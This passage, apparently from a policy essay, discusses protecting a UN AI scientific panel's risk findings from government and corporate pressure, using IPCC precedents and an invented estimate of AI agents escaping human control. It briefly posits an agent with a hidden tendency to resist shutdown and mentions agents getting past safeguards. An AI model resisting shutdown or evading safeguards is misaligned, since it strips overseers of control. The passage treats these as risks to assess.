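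Counts should include people who took no position, both here and for probability estimates. The panel should also report the dissenters' areas of expertise. If five of the seven dissenters in the example test safeguards for a living, their view deserves more weight than their number alone would give it, as the Energy Department's view did in 2002.

The panel should treat the interests of dissenters and of the majority in the same way. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's July report names its donors but contains no declarations of interest by individual members. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Public declarations would let readers recalculate the share of dissenters after excluding members with a particular interest. If two of the seven dissenters and two of the other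 33 members worked for companies, excluding all four would leave 5 dissenters out of 36, or about 14% instead of 17.5%, so most of the dissent would remain. If all four company employees had dissented, excluding them would leave 3 out of 36, or about 8%.

Disclosing who dissented can put some members at risk. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and 34 of those countries have only one member, so even a description as vague as "a member from West Africa" narrows the field to a handful of people. Some governments punish citizens who contradict them abroad, and some employers do too. The Court of Justice of the European Union deals with a milder form of this problem by publishing no dissents. Its judges depend on their home governments for reappointment, and issuing a single judgment prevents a government from seeing how its judge voted.

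An AI panel doesn't have to go that far. A member at risk could confidentially support a statement that someone else has signed, and the panel could attribute it to "seven members, one of them unnamed". The co-chairs would confirm the number and check the unnamed member's interests. Webster's two co-signers on BEIR III show that members will support a colleague's text when they agree with it. If nobody will sign, the co-chairs could publish a paraphrase that the member has approved, with a note that they know who holds the view. Readers should trust such a statement somewhat less, because they can't check the author's record, but they can still examine the argument.

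The line recording a dissent should stay with its finding in every shorter version, including the press release and the slides for ministers. Officials who prepare a public summary usually want to save space, and a dissent looks easy to cut. In October 2002, one more sentence in the US government's public summary of its intelligence on Iraq's weapons programs would have told readers that the government's own centrifuge specialists doubted that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges.

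## Protecting findings from pressure by governments and companies

A government that dislikes a finding about extreme risk can usually undermine it without proving it wrong, by keeping the subject out of the panel's mandate, nominating members who doubt the finding, withholding money, or asking for a sentence to be removed from the summary. Companies have no vote at the UN, but they have influence because they own most of the evidence.

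Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel wants to report a 4% chance that AI agents permanently escape human control by 2040. Someone could stop or soften this finding at seven points: the mandate, the appointment of members, funding, access to evidence, drafting, approval and the launch.

### Writing the mandate

When governments negotiated the UN panel's founding resolution in 2025, they disagreed about how much control to keep. In March the Group of 77 (2025), which negotiates for 134 developing countries and spoke jointly with China, asked for a plenary of government representatives and a steering bureau elected by states, with independent scientists doing the assessments in working groups. The plan resembled the IPCC's structure, and the group defended it as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries,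 wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the talks, tried two compromises. Their first draft paired 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General with a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Their May draft proposed a single 40-member panel. States and the Secretary-General would each have supplied half of the committee that selected its members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The panel would also have reported twice a year to a "Plenary on AI". The next draft dropped the selection committee and the plenary.

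Developing countries lost that argument but did better on funding and conflicts of interest. The June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests and did not require donations to be published. The final resolution requires both. The Group of 77 had asked for transparent funding in March, and Oweke recalls wide agreement that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Companies also took part in the talks. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications firms, sent comments on the first draft about how to make the two new UN bodies as flexible as possible.

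The resolution does not specify how the panel should reach decisions or review its drafts. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The IPCC's governments, by contrast, decide its rules in plenary. This lets the new panel write strict rules for itself without anyone else's approval. Until it does, a member who thinks someone has improperly softened the 4% finding has no rule to cite.

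Governments also kept the power to reopen the panel's mandate. The UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027, so if it angers enough governments, they could narrow the mandate within months. Members hold their seats until February 2029, but they can be aware of this risk even if no government threatens it openly.

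### Choosing the members

The United States let the Assembly adopt the resolution creating the panel without a vote in August 2025, but six months later it forced a recorded vote on the members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 states cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer also quotes her refusing to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence and calling the selection "nontransparent".

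Ukraine objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that the expert helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list as a whole, so it could act on Ukraine's complaint only by rejecting all 40 experts. Voting on the whole list does protect scientists, because a government cannot strike out one whose work it dislikes.

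The limit of two members per nationality or affiliation protects the panel well against pressure from a single government, even one as powerful as the United States or China. It protects much less against pressure from an industry, because twenty companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats without breaking the rule. Four members hold their main posts at large US technology companies, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal scientist at Microsoft as members.

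The panel's four members from industry can't outvote the other 36, and the panel would understand frontier systems less well without anyone from industry. But these four could still influence its findings informally. On a question such as how often agents get past their safeguards, they may be the only members who have seen a company's internal results, and they may be unable to discuss them. If they look doubtful about a finding, their colleagues might defer to them without hearing their reasons.

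As UN experts, members formally promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This bars them from taking orders from an employer, but it can't stop them from guessing what the employer would prefer.

### Money and staff

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on voluntary donations because the Assembly gave it staff support only "within existing resources". In its July report, the panel thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from help in kind. They say this is not evidence of capture. But readers can't tell whether the panel could survive losing its largest donor, which determines how much power that donor has.

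The panel already needs money from governments. In June 2026, Bengio told the Assembly that a meeting in Madrid had been vital for the report and asked governments to pay for more meetings, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Spain had offered to host the Madrid meeting, which was the panel's first in person. It is also one of the three donor governments and had helped to run the talks on the resolution. Spain may simply be generous, but a panel that relies on so few governments would find it awkward to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them.

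The resolution also invites the private sector to contribute, and its only safeguard is that donations must be public. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A link to an investor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The panel could answer such stories much more easily if it published each member's declaration and listed the discussions that member sat out.

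Tucker and colleagues propose pooling donations, so that no government pays for a particular report. They also want a standing committee to decide when a member should withdraw from a discussion. Pooling would work best with many small donors, because if one country supplies half the pool, everybody will still know whose money it is. Funding free of possible conflicts of interest is also hard to find in this field. For example, the Omidyar Network has funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism and disclosed the grant beneath it.

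The panel's staff come from the UN, whose agencies compete for influence over AI policy. Governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Oweke, but that office now coordinates it. The July report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three people from the UN's university who helped with drafting and editing. The drafting staff answer to the panel on the content of its reports. This is a sensible safeguard because someone who shortens a paragraph can change a finding as much as a delegate can.

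### Evidence that companies hold

The panel can't demand data from anyone. Ressa said at the launch that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share", according to the United Nations transcript. She added that private companies had produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Someone who wants to know how often a company's unreleased model disobeys its instructions has to ask the company, whereas a climate scientist who distrusts one set of temperature records can usually find another.

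In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cooperated with the testing organisation METR by giving it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. A panel estimating the 4% would badly need this information, because many researchers fear that AI could improve faster than anyone can make it safe.

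Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help others who wanted to speed up theirs. But it also meant that the company under review decided what the public could see. METR's published conclusion was still unflattering, and METR separately said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Outside access therefore allowed METR to correct the company's account, although readers could not check the correction.

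A company can mislead a panel without redacting or falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to share. Suppose an AI agent either has a hidden tendency to resist shutdown or does not, and a panel starts out thinking each equally likely. A company runs five independent tests. Each has a 50% chance of revealing the tendency if it exists, and none ever gives a false alarm. The value of a clean result depends on how the panel came to see it:

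| What the panel sees | Chance of a clean result if the tendency exists | Panel's new estimate that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| One clean test that the company picked from the five | 97% | 49% |
| One clean test that the panel picked at random | 50% | 33% |
| All five tests, all clean | 3% | 3% |

A company that runs many tests and chooses which to show can almost always find one that found no problem, so the panel learns almost nothing from seeing it. The panel should therefore first ask how many tests the company ran, then ask for the results. The company's answer would be easier to trust if it had registered its tests in advance, as medical researchers do with drug trials.

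Tucker and colleagues found the panel vulnerable to pressure from companies. The panel warns in its July report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel may have had little other evidence to use, but it could at least state where the evidence for each risk finding came from, so that a minister could see whether the 4% estimate depends on company data.

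Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Any outside researcher testing them through the public service would have had to stop.

When a company has legitimate reasons for secrecy, the best available option is confidential access. A few panel members without company ties could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports, weakens or does not affect the finding. They should also describe what kind of material the company removed and why. The company would have to agree to this, and might refuse if it expected a bad result. The panel could then name companies that refuse, which requires no money or new powers.

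### Drafting towards the centre

Once members have their evidence, they put pressure on one another. The panel wrote its July report in about six weeks, through seven working groups. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. Its meetings were also open to all members, so they could learn about deleted paragraphs before the report was published. Open meetings help only members who have time to attend, though, and most already had two or three meetings a week.

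Ressa told the Assembly in June that the panel had felt the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field, but had resisted it. She also said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch she called it "the minimum we all agree on".

Ressa's description of the report as the minimum its 40 members share is rather worrying. Even without a government's request, a panel that publishes only its minimum leaves out the upper part of the range, much as the IPCC's table did for sea-level rise in 2007. The description also conflicts with the report's disclaimer that no member need endorse every point. The disclaimer is unnecessary if all 40 accept everything in the report, and if some do not, the report is not the minimum they share.

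The panel's members have had little outside help with checking their findings. Bengio said in June that the panel might set up a way to consult experts and others outside its membership. Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. In September, the panel used a thematic brief to cover loss of control, the subject on which overstating or understating the risk would probably matter most.

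### Approval, line by line

Unlike the UN panel, the IPCC is subject to government approval. Government delegates meet the authors for about a week to agree the Summary for Policymakers, which condenses a report of a thousand pages or more. The chair takes them through the draft one sentence at a time. If a delegation objects, the authors explain the evidence and small groups try new wording. A sentence passes when nobody still objects. Governments then accept the long chapters without line-by-line review.

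The authors can reject a change to the summary that contradicts the chapters. This protects against false statements but does little against omissions, because leaving out a finding doesn't contradict the chapters.

The rule of consensus makes omissions likely. Suppose 100 governments attend and each independently has just a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence. The chance that nobody objects is:

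0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Authors can often save the other 63% of these sentences by rewording them. The hardest to save are those that would make a government lose money or bargaining power, however good the evidence is.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions had grown in the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Governments were preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement the following year, and the 1992 climate treaty had placed heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. A graph of newer emitters could support an argument for changing how those duties were divided. Some governments objected to the figures, and when the session could not agree on a replacement, it removed them, along with text that relied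 on the same groups. The figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter that governments had treated text as unacceptable when it conflicted with their negotiating positions, and that about three-quarters of his section of the summary had been removed. He suggested calling the result a "Summary *by* Policymakers". In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who had also worked on the report, likewise regretted the loss of the figures.

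*Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the report, gives a different account of the episode. It argues that the choice of groups had never been a purely technical matter. Suppose rich countries with 1 billion people emit 15 billion tonnes a year, and middle-income countries with 2.5 billion people emit 20 billion. The middle-income group looks like the larger problem on a graph of total emissions, but a graph of emissions per person would show it at 8 tonnes and the rich group at 15. Both graphs would be accurate, and a delegate from a middle-income country would have good reason to ask why the report used the first.

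Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation report, and Jan Minx defended the cooperation between scientists and governments in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014). The usual argument for approval is that it commits the participating governments to the text. A minister can dismiss a scientist's report more easily than a sentence that the country's own delegate accepted. In 2021, for example, governments that depend on oil exports joined the others in approving the statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal".

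The objection in Berlin was legitimate, because the grouping was a choice. But the session could have printed the totals and the figures per person side by side, and instead it left both out of the summary. The argument that approval binds governments also applies only to what they approved, not to the figures they removed.

Governments have since been fighting over when the next IPCC reports should be finished. The European Union, small island states and others want the three main reports in time for 2028, when countries will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. China, India and Saudi Arabia are among those that have resisted, partly because they say researchers in developing countries need longer to contribute. Sessions in 2024 and 2025 ended without agreement on the full schedule. In June 2026, Oweke still cited the standoff as a sign that approval had become harder as climate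 science became more politicised. The case for more time is reasonable, but delaying a finding until after a decision keeps it from informing that decision, much as deleting it would.

An AI panel would be easier to block this way because a few countries have so much at stake. Ressa said that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. If the panel needed consensus, either the American or the Chinese delegation could remove the 4% finding by itself. The resolution protects the UN panel's findings from deletion because no government approves its text, and from delay because its report is due every year.

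### The launch

Nobody can change the text by the time of the launch, so pressure shifts to what people will remember of it. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the press conference on 1 July 2026 with his own message to governments: "Do not wait." He then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Leaving was a good gesture, but his instruction was already part of the story, and a government that wants to wait can now describe the science as the UN leadership's campaign.

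Reporters pressed the co-chairs for recommendations at least four times, but the co-chairs declined to give any. Bengio said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the truth, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to separate evidence from preferences. The co-chairs had more difficulty separating their own roles. Ressa said at one point that she was no longer speaking as a panel chair, but few headlines would mention that.

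Companies had better access to leaders than the panel did that summer. On the day of the launch, according to Common Dreams, news broke that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening a separate commission on AI. Its co-chair was the head of the software company Salesforce, and its members included the head of Amazon. It was to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the governments' dialogue ended. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that AI executives also sat at the leaders' table of the G7 summit in Évian. A company that dislikes a finding doesn't need to get it changed if its chief executive can tell a president in person why it is exaggerated.

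The panel can best protect its findings at this stage by writing its own press summary and publicly correcting misquotations. The summary should state the conditions and any dissent in the same sentence as the 4% estimate or in the next one. The panel could also give all governments the text at the same time, so that none has time to prepare a rebuttal before the others have read it.

### What isolation costs

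Governments may ignore a panel's report if they have no say in its text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is one test of this. Its authors had full discretion over the content, while 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed in February 2026. The United States also opposed the General Assembly's appointment of the UN panel, which took effect six days after the second edition appeared on Bengio's website.

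The climate case suggests that lack of control over the text was not why Washington stayed away. American delegates had helped to approve the IPCC's summaries line by line for decades, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. Taking part in approval may bind a government that wants to stay in the system, but it did not keep the United States in. An AI panel that gave up control of its findings to win American support might therefore lose both the control and the support.

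The response from developing countries is more encouraging. They had wanted a plenary and did not get one, yet in February Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on the panel's members. In June its delegate, speaking only for Uruguay, welcomed "such an impartial panel". But the panel had not yet published anything that would cost those countries money, so their support will mean more if it continues after an unwelcome finding.

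Some designs would let governments speak without letting them decide:

| Design | What governments get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published comments with the authors' replies | A public answer to every objection | Hundreds of comments could swamp a small panel |
| Approval of the outline but not the findings | Control over which questions the panel studies | They could leave out the dangerous questions |
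| A public record of every change to a risk statement | Proof that rivals did not rewrite the text | Bargaining may move to private calls |
| Line-by-line approval | A veto over the summary | Omissions, delay and pressure on authors |

The first design has a precedent in the IPCC, which publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts, with the authors' responses, once a report is finished. A government that objects in writing has to give a reason that other scientists can read, which discourages objections meant only to protect its negotiating position. However, countries with large ministries would write most of the comments, so the panel could limit each government to a few pages and help smaller countries take part.

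If governments approved the outline of each report, one of them could strike out the chapter on loss of control before anyone had estimated the risk. Governments have already excluded military AI at this stage. It would be safer to let them add questions to the panel's list but not delete any.

The third design deals most directly with extreme risks, because a tail estimate can vanish through a few small edits that each seem reasonable. A record for the invented finding might look like this:

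| Version | Wording | Who asked, and why |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "a 4% chance … by 2040" | Drafting group: the median of 31 members' estimates |
| Second draft | "a 1% to 9% chance … by 2040" | Two members: the median hid the spread |
| Proposed, rejected | "cannot be ruled out" | A government, in written comments: the evidence is too weak for numbers |
| Final | "a 1% to 9% chance … by 2040 (low confidence)" | The panel: it accepted the point about evidence and kept the numbers |

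Readers can see that the government's objection improved the text without removing the estimate. The record should name governments and companies but not individual members, who may need anonymity for the same reason dissenters do. UNSCEAR did part of this in 1958, when it put its two failed proposals in footnotes.

People will try to influence the report without leaving a written record. A delegate can telephone a panel member before the first draft exists, and a member can leave out an estimate without being asked to. The panel can make this harder by collecting members' estimates privately before drafting begins and publishing the full set with the report. If the estimates run up to 9% and the summary stops at 4%, anyone can then ask why the higher estimates were left out.
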